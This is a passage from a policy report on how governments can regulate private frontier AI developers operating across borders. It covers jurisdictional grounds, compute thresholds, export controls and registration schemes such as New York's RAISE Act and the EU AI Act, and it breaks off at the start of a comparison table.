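# Governing private AI developers that operate across borders: compulsory registration, audits and participation without a veto

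## Who the developers are and why rules made for states miss them

Private companies, known as developers or labs, build nearly all frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They train these models with very large amounts of computing power ("compute") and sell access to them around the world. Most international security regimes date from a time when dangerous technology belonged to governments, and they place their duties on governments. A developer can therefore be among the most important actors in its field and still have no obligations of its own under those regimes.

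Companies came to dominate AI development only recently. In 2014 academic institutions still released most machine-learning models. By 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, puts industry's share of notable models at nearly 90 percent for 2024 and contrasts AI with the early internet. The US Defense Department set the internet's research agenda and federal agencies defined its protocols, so the state kept some control over the foundations after businesses moved in. AI firms built the foundations of their technology with their own capital, so governments have trouble seeing where it is heading, according to Kim. The firms themselves only partly know, since they often find out what a model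 can do after training it.

### A Delaware company with users abroad

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient example because it has just listed on the stock market. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with its head office in San Francisco. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

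Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think these arrangements leave the company wide leeway in measuring its own benefit to society. The trustees and founders can restrain the management, but they are not a public authority. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation. It was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for its own listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a record $81.3 billion offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anyone can now buy them, but the company is still private in the sense that no government runs it.

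Some governments have money in Anthropic. GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves, led a $30 billion funding round in February with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May, and lists GIC, Temasek, MGX and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix among the investors (Anthropic, 2026). Temasek belongs to the Singaporean state, and MGX is a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi.

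Anthropic owns little of the hardware it depends on. According to its prospectus, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November put all of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Anthropic has promised the three big cloud companies minimum payments of $121.3 billion (Google), $110 billion (Amazon) and $44.9 billion (Microsoft). It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

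These suppliers are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, and has begun leasing chips for dedicated data centres that partners run for it. For a regulator, this means that other firms hold some of the records of what Anthropic runs and some of the physical means of stopping it.

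Part of the SpaceX capacity is at two sites named Colossus, in the Memphis area of Tennessee. Anthropic has also explored adding capacity in Australia through third-party partners, partly because some customers there must keep their data in the country. It mentioned this when it announced an office in Sydney, its fourth in the Asia-Pacific region after Tokyo, Bengaluru and Seoul. In Europe it had offices in London, Dublin and Zurich by November 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced two more, in Paris and Munich. Its users are spread more widely than its staff. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. It then had more than 300,000 business customers, and Claude's users included the European Parliament.

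A company like this is "transnational" because the things a regulator might want to reach (its legal entity, money, chips, staff and users) are in several countries and so under several governments. Anthropic still has a home state, the US, whose actions can have effects far beyond its borders. In mid-2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, over a suspected way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to the problem, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Anthropic then announced that the model would return "globally" on 1 July. Users in Seoul or Dublin had to wait until the dispute between Anthropic, its cloud supplier and officials in Washington ended.

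### From treaty to company

Treaties bind the states, and sometimes the international organisations, that accept them. A company such as Anthropic cannot ratify a treaty. For the treaty's rules to reach it, a state normally has to join, impose the duty on companies under its authority through national law, and enforce that law. If a state stays out, neither it nor its companies owe anything under the treaty, unless another country's law reaches those companies.

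Suppose thirty states agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, but the United States did not join. The cap would not bind Anthropic at home. If France and Germany had joined, they could pass laws covering the company's offices and sales in their territory. How far they could regulate what the company does at a data centre in Tennessee depends on the grounds on which a state may claim power over conduct abroad.

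Governments also hesitate to use the powers they have. According to the essay in Just Security, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and those with the greatest leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. The essay also argues that the structure of international organisations suits private participants badly and often excludes them on principle. That leaves two options: let the companies take part, or break them up until the existing structures can cope with them. China did the second to its technology giants between 2020 and 2023, and trillions of dollars of share value disappeared. Washington or Brussels would probably not accept such a loss, according to the essay.

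### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many proposals for governing AI start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and guard against military ones. By mid-2023, both Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed a similar agency for AI (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, invoked the same model in 2026 and suggested that China might take part.

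Nuclear weapons programmes belong to states, but many civilian reactors, like the AI developers in this report, do not. In the United States, private companies operate most civilian reactors. International rules can still reach these reactors through the state, which licenses their construction and operation and keeps an account of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Where a safeguards agreement with the IAEA applies, inspectors also visit power plants and research reactors to check that material has not gone to a weapons programme. The government holds the international obligation even when the site is privately owned.

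Frontier AI has no equivalent chain of responsibility. A US executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models and set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access before release, according to The Cairo Review. China requires companies to file and register models and has many other ways of steering them. No international inspector checks either country's account of the compute its companies use.

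Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the physical side of AI is nevertheless similar enough to nuclear energy to borrow from nuclear regulation. Frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive facilities and a regular supply of advanced chips, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. The supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Belfield expected that a leading training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. By May 2026 Anthropic had signed for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Construction on that scale is hard to hide, even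 if those contracts cover many sites and include capacity for serving customers as well as training.

Concentration also gives governments leverage. They could let companies accumulate advanced chips only if the companies accept oversight, and ask them for a structured argument that a planned training run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear regulators do for power plants.

Critics reply that chips are a poor substitute for uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the nuclear regime works as an export cartel, which needs something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The commentary accepts that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, that TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, and that Nvidia dominates chip design. But it predicts that this will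 be temporary. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms draw more performance from the same hardware. Moreover, a trained model is software that people can copy indefinitely, and its developer usually makes money by spreading its use.

AI's generality is a further difficulty, because a regime for nuclear weapons can target one application, while AI has uses in almost every sector, most of them harmless. Afina and Lewis add that inspectors can expose a secret nuclear programme from tiny traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which have measurable signatures, and that software has no equivalent. In 2023 they also objected that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. That objection has been somewhat weaker since 2026, when Anthropic withheld its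 Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities, though these fall well short of the threat to humanity that Afina and Lewis had in mind.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different stages of a model's life. Belfield focuses mostly on training, which still takes place in a few very large facilities, while the critics focus mostly on what happens once someone can copy the model. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to supervising the companies that train frontier models, but a bad guide to containing a model after it has spread. Belfield acknowledges that even the case for using it to supervise companies would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs, or if developers learned to spread a run across many smaller sites.

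Compute is also harder to account for than plutonium. An inspector can weigh stored plutonium today to check what the operator recorded last year. After a training run, the chips remain but the computation is over, so an inspector who arrives later depends on records of it.

### The words for duties and powers

The unit in those records is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, and in 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach it. A cluster of 100,000 would need about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice. Governments use training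 compute as a stand-in for danger because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists.

Registration is a duty to file specified information with an authority. It does not by itself require permission to act, whereas a licence is permission the authority must grant before the activity starts. Everyday usage blurs the two. For example, Anthropic's S-1 is called a "registration statement", but the company could not sell its shares until the statement took effect.

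In an audit, an independent party examines whether a developer's claims and conduct meet a stated standard. A compute audit covers how much compute a developer has, how much it has used, and for what. Financial auditing illustrates the idea. Auditors had examined the 2023 to 2025 accounts in Anthropic's prospectus but not those for the first half of 2026, so investors had to rely more heavily on the company's word for that later period.

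A decision right is a formal power to help make, block or change a binding decision, and a party has a veto when the decision cannot go ahead without its consent. At Anthropic, the founders have 50.1% of the vote on ordinary stockholder resolutions, so they have a veto and can also pass a resolution alone. Holders of another class of stock, mainly strategic business partners, have the same economic rights as ordinary stockholders but generally no vote. Consultative status in international bodies is similar, since it gives a right to be informed, attend and speak without voting. The default rule, which determines what happens if an authority fails to decide in time, can matter as much as the votes, because a company with no vote can still gain from delay if silence counts as approval.

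A company can also refuse a customer without having any power over the law. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon resisted even this veto over uses of Anthropic's own product.

Regulators have a reason to hear from developers because they need what the developers know. But some companies already work through governments as proxies, and an article in Just Security calls this arguably the definition of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. Governments have to decide which duties they can impose on companies spread across so many jurisdictions, and how much say those companies should have over the duties.

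## How a government gets legal power over a company based elsewhere

Before a government can regulate a company, it needs some connection to the company or to what the company does. International law separates the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state can often pass laws about conduct abroad, for example when the company is one of its own or when the conduct has serious effects at home. It cannot send officials into another state to enforce those laws unless that state agrees, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case in 1927. France could therefore make Anthropic report a training run in Tennessee as a condition of selling in France, but it could not send inspectors to the data centre without US consent.

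Every national law on frontier AI faces the problem of reaching companies based elsewhere. In 2024, while the UK government was preparing a frontier AI bill, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues argued in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that even a national bill had to be international in scope. A government can base its legal power over a company on where the company is incorporated, where it trains its models, where it sells, how large its corporate group is, or which chips or cloud services it depends on.

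### Where the company is incorporated and where it trains

A company's home state has the widest powers over it. It can make the company register, hand over documents from any of its offices, or stop a project altogether. Its orders can also affect people elsewhere, as happened to foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. But only the home state has these powers, and it may not want to use them. If the US government prefers voluntary arrangements, no other government can regulate Anthropic on the ground that it is a Delaware company. A developer can also incorporate in another country, or put a model into a foreign subsidiary.

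A state where training takes place has power over the machines, whoever rents them. It can send inspectors, demand records from the data centre's operator and, in an extreme case, have the electricity cut off. Belfield combines the two grounds, asking how a government could get assurance about any frontier system trained on its territory, or trained anywhere by a company headquartered there. The duties he describes include notifying the government before a frontier training run starts, explaining how the company protects the model from theft, and sharing safety test results.

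The training state's power is short-lived, however. Once training ends, the developer can move the finished model to another country and delete it from the data centre. It can also choose a different country for its next run. The state also has to know about the run, which is difficult if the data centre's operator rents out machines without asking what customers do with them.

### Where it sells

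The EU has the most developed law that uses sale as the basis for jurisdiction. Its AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The definition of a provider, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, also covers companies that supply a model free of charge.

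A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before the model goes on the market. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other duties, and must keep the documentation available for ten years. It must also give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, any information the office needs to establish compliance, provided the office gives reasons for its request. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

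European regulators have used this requirement for years. Friedl (2025) finds it in the EU's data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the rules for medical devices, among others. The European Commission's *Article 22* sets out the same requirement for foreign providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the AI Act. Authorities can serve papers on the representative. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the AI Office can also act on the provider itself by evaluating models, requesting information and corrective measures, and imposing sanctions.

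The representative holds documents but does not control the computers or the model. A dishonest developer could give it false figures, and it would have few ways of finding out. The approach also depends on the size of the market. Few developers would give up the whole EU to avoid some paperwork, but if a small country made the same demand, a developer might stop selling there.

### How large the corporate group is and who owns it

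Laws mostly use revenue to decide which companies are big enough to regulate. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a large group from avoiding the duties by putting its model into a small subsidiary. A government can also demand the group's accounts and base fines on its worldwide revenue. But revenue earned in Japan does not give Brazil legal power over a company, so a revenue test must be combined with one of the other grounds. A revenue test also misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but sold nothing.

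Some rules look at ownership instead. The most important recent example is an American rule about chips.

### Who controls the chips and the cloud

The United States requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries, and these controls still apply when someone resells the chips abroad. Until November 2026 they had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in a third country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access.

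The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement also applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is in one of those countries, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

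The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. It exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent. If a Malaysian firm wants these chips for a data centre in Johor, its supplier must therefore obtain a licence, whereas a supplier to a qualifying American firm there only has to file a report.

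The US can use this power even where it has no other connection to the developer. It can attach conditions to a licence, and the data centre's operator has to accept them or do without the chips. But very few governments can do this, and enforcement depends on knowing who is really using a rented machine.

Cloud providers are well placed to find out, because they know who pays them and roughly how much compute each customer uses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a global registry based on this knowledge. Owners of large clusters would report each cluster's location and computing capacity, and any transfer of part of it to a country outside the scheme. They would also verify customers' identities, as banks do, then report who has access and for what purpose. A US executive order of 2023 contained some similar reporting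 duties, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The November rule gives providers a new reason to check who owns each customer, because they cannot otherwise tell whether they need a licence. Customer checks are less useful against a developer that owns its data centres or spreads its work over several providers.

China is building its own controls on AI technology leaving the country. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. They took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering at once. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete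 on 16 October.

According to Rong (荣, 2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model uses at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. Providers could not export any model trained on what China classes as "core data".

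The ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China, as Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. Answering foreign users through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to a model) is not an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports this exclusion. Within a week, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with state media and quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

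The US now restricts remote use of its chips, while China would not restrict remote use of its models. This is probably because customers who rent a chip get everything it can do, but they can send questions to a model without ever receiving the model itself.

### One company in four countries

Suppose a company incorporated in country A trains a model in a rented data centre in B, stores it on servers in C, and serves customers in D from there. Suppose also that each government has passed the strongest law its position allows.

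| Country | Require registration | Inspect computers | Demand documents | Stop sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (incorporation) | Yes, of the company and all its models | Only those in A | Yes, including documents the company keeps abroad | Yes, everywhere, by ordering the company to stop |
| B (training) | Yes, of the data centre and the training run | Yes, in B | Yes, from the data centre's operator | No, but it can halt training |
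| C (storage) | Yes, of the servers and the model on them | Yes, in C | Yes, from the hosting company | Only by shutting down the servers |
| D (sales) | Yes, as a condition of selling | No | Yes, through a local representative | Yes, but only in D |

D has users to protect but cannot inspect any of the machines. If it doubts the company's figure for training compute, it must ask B to check, and B has no duty to help unless the two have an agreement. D's best option on its own is to refuse the model until the company produces convincing evidence.

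Country A can order the company to bring home its records from B, but B may have a secrecy law that forbids this, which would force the company to break one law or the other. C's police could seize the model, even though C seems to have the least to do with the business. That would interrupt service in D until the company started another copy elsewhere.

There may also be a country E, whose firms designed the chips in B. E has no connection to the developer, but under a rule like the American one, it could still have refused to let the chips go to B or set conditions on their use.

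### Models nobody sells and models anyone can copy

If the company never sells the model and only uses it for its own research, D loses all its powers. This could happen under the AI Act, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model, as given in Springlex, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, suggests that the relevant duties should always apply to models posing systemic risk. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself.

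An AI model that writes its developer's code or searches for weaknesses in software can do harm before anyone buys it, and thieves can steal it. LawAI, a research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that rely on a measurable stand-in and fail when the stand-in no longer fits their purpose. One of its examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so it did not break the treaty. Sale is a similar stand-in for danger, and it worked reasonably well for toys and medical devices, which mostly do harm after someone buys them. To cover AI models used internally, a government needs a rule based on where the developer is incorporated or where it trains the model, and only a few governments can use either.

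Releasing an open model for free still counts as placing it on the EU market. The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from appointing an authorised representative unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The exemption therefore doesn't cover the most capable open models. But once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor the AI Office can recall those copies. A government can then regulate only the companies that host the model or build products on it.

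China's draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication, and gives automatic licences for new open releases. Rong notes that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. The open versions of Kimi and Qwen largely escape the controls, but ERNIE does not because it is closed. A company could therefore avoid an export licence by publishing its model, which would give foreigners more of the technology than a licence would have.

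### Whether strict rules drive developers away

Companies do move, sometimes quickly. Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent attracted wide attention in early 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. According to Rong, the case pushed China towards its new export controls, which cover foreign takeovers of companies that own listed technology.

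The Manus case shows that a company can move its head office within months, and that its old home state may still be able to stop what it does next. The case is weaker evidence about safety rules, because the deciding issue was the sale of technology developed in China to an American buyer. Researchers at Fudan University criticised the move for the same reason.

Cryptocurrency is a closer test case. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, miners moved large numbers of machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere within months, so computing hardware can leave a country that bans its use. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that started in China, left after a crackdown in 2017 and spent years without a clear headquarters. But it still had American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

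The evidence from AI itself is mixed. In 2024 Meta withheld image-handling models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. But Anthropic announced its Paris and Munich offices after the AI Act became law, though an office is much easier to open than a training site.

Whether strict rules drive developers away therefore depends on the kind of rule. A developer cannot escape a rule about sales by moving, because the rule applies to anyone who sells in that market. It can hold back products, as Meta did, but local users then go without them. A rule about training is easier to avoid, because a developer can build its next data centre elsewhere. Existing sites are harder to abandon than racks of Bitcoin machines, since a developer like Anthropic has committed to paying for computing capacity for many years. Rules based on incorporation fall in between, and the Manus case suggests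 that a determined home state can make leaving very difficult.

### Which rules need to be international

National rules already differ in ways that matter to developers. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the compute limit in China's draft. It might still be restricted in China because of its size or ranking. A company that sells worldwide can follow the strictest rule everywhere or offer different versions in different countries. Either option costs money, though not every difference between countries justifies a treaty.

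*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine areas of policy against four reasons for states to act together: harm may cross borders, companies may move their activities to the country with the weakest rules, some governments may lack the capacity to regulate on their own, and national rules may need to fit together. It finds strong benefits from international action on oversight of compute providers, records of where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution and the reduction of bias.

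If American cloud companies turn away a suspicious customer, it can try a provider in a country that requires no checks, so the American checks achieve little on their own. Governments benefit from cooperating on evaluations mainly because they can share the work. Thirty governments do not each need to test the same model for the same dangers, and many could not do it well.

The result for chip distribution is more surprising, given how much Belfield and others expect from control over chips. This may be because the few countries that dominate the supply can already restrict it without a wider agreement, and would have to give up some of that power to get one. A government that has a market but makes no chips might have no say over who receives them without an agreement.

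## Compulsory registration

In the example of a company spread over four countries, all four governments could require it to register, whatever their connection to it. A government can require registration without inspectors or an agreement with another state. The company files its information, keeps it up to date, and can continue operating without waiting for permission.

States have long used registers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) cites the Qin dynasty, which imposed surnames on China's population, and the maps that early states drew to tax land. Hadfield argues that governments today know much less about frontier AI than about other industries. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, or test a medical device against published science. But almost nobody outside the leading companies can repeat a frontier training run, and trade secrecy protects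 most of what a company learns from one.

Hadfield also wrote that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York State is now setting one up.

### What New York asks for

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, opened the registration portal on 10 November, and companies have until 1 January to register (both dates are from EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

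The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses two tests to decide who is covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to register, but frontier developers with less revenue must still report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model.

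The Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York, wherever those companies have their head offices. A developer in Toronto that serves New Yorkers therefore has the same duty as one in Manhattan.

The company files a "disclosure statement". According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it must contain:

- the company's name and every name under which it does business
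- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- three people whom the office can contact with questions.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. It also pays a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. If a company doesn't file, or files false information and fails to correct it, the office can hold a hearing and charge it $1,000 a day. A state spokesperson declined to say what other action the state might take against companies that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

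The rule on owners requires less disclosure from a developer once it goes public. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic, whose shares now trade on Nasdaq, might have nobody to list, depending on whether the office treats its seven founders as a single owner and their votes as ownership. The state will have to look up a listed company's other large shareholders in its securities filings, which name most of them.

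New York will learn who runs each company and whom to contact, but none of the required items concerns the technology. The statute does not require the statement to include how many models the company has, how much compute it used or where its data centres are. DIGIT could probably ask for some of this, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

### Companies, models, training runs and data centres

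A government could register companies, models, training runs or the data centres where training happens, and its choice affects what it finds out and when.

A register of companies is short and changes slowly. It is useful for sending letters, serving legal papers and collecting fees. A register of models gives officials technical information, but someone has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Developers update their models often, so requiring a new entry for every update would make the important updates hard to find.

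If a developer must register a training run before it begins, the government learns about a model before it exists. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, imposed this type of duty by requiring developers to tell the government when they were training a model above a set size, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. But a filing made before training can only describe a plan, because there are no test results yet.

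The same order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips, to report its location and computing power. The owner of a cluster is often not the developer using it, so these reports give officials a second source to check against developers' filings. If a developer reports a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a site whose owner has reported too little computing power for it, at least one of the two filings must be wrong.

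### A register that customers have to check

The idea of a national register of frontier models dates from July 2023, when Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed one for the United States. (Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.) They suggested starting just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield explains that they chose this threshold because governments no longer knew what companies were building beyond it, not because danger starts there. They expected the threshold to move.

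Under the proposal, a developer would have to register a model before deploying it in the country. It would disclose the compute and data used in training, the number of parameters, the sources of the data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It wouldn't have to pass a test or meet a standard, but it could face penalties for fraud or for leaving things out. Only the government would see the information.

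McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned this into a detailed design in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Their list of fields adds the type of model architecture, the hardware, the model's security measures, whether the model is open, and how the developer monitors it after release. Developers would check their entries twice a year. To limit the work, they could group related models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones. National governments would run the registers themselves, in formats that other countries could use.

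Both proposals rely on customers to enforce registration. An employer has to check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and a bank has to check that a company asking for a loan exists. Similarly, a business that bought access to a frontier model would have to check that the model was registered, and could face a penalty for failing to check. McKernon and colleagues rank this above fines on the developer, as the main way to secure compliance.

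Penalizing the use of unregistered models would be particularly useful to a country that has customers but no developers. Such a country may have no practical way to punish a company in San Francisco, but it can punish a bank in its own capital for using an unregistered model. The foreign developer would then have to register if it wanted the bank's business.

China already uses a version of this idea. Its rules on synthetic media require app stores to check whether an app has the necessary filings, and its internet regulator has told app operators to display the name and filing number of any generative model they use from another provider.

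Customer checks also let the government stop a model quickly, because businesses would have to stop using it if officials suspended its registration. Hadfield suggests that software could check the registration each time a customer sends a request, so that a suspension would take effect almost at once. That would be valuable if a model turned out to help people make biological weapons. But a suspension would also cut off every hospital and power company that relied on the model for something harmless, so a government would need a procedure for exceptions and appeals before it used this power.

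The checks work less well for open models, because a company that has downloaded one can run it without contacting anyone. Hadfield leaves open whether such internal use should require a check, partly because, Hadfield says, open models are considerably smaller than GPT-4. That claim was already out of date, since Meta's open Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train according to Meta, nearly twice Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

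Both proposals also tie registration to deployment, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without registering it. New York's duty is broader in this respect because it applies to a large developer that develops or operates a frontier model in the state, even if it has released nothing.

### How the laws differ

The EU's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of each model whose training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. They must do so within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, they usually know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, so the Commission may hear of it during training.

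The provider has to show that the model meets the condition. It can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties for systemic-risk models apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it of the model. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

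China requires services to register based on their possible influence on the public. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. They describe the service and the type of algorithm, submit a security self-assessment, and supply a text for publication. The regulator issues a filing number, which the provider must display.

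For generative AI, the procedure is officially called "filing" but is much closer to a licence. Under rules from 2023, a provider that offers such a service to the public must also carry out a security assessment, and in practice it waits for the regulator to accept its filing before launch. Hadfield describes a draft Chinese security standard from 2024 that requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

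California has no register. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold, whatever their size, must publish a report with each new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as relying on companies to design and disclose their safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The state receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but no statement of which developers the law covers. An official who wanted a complete list of developers would have to compile it from other sources.

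| | New York | European Union | China | California |
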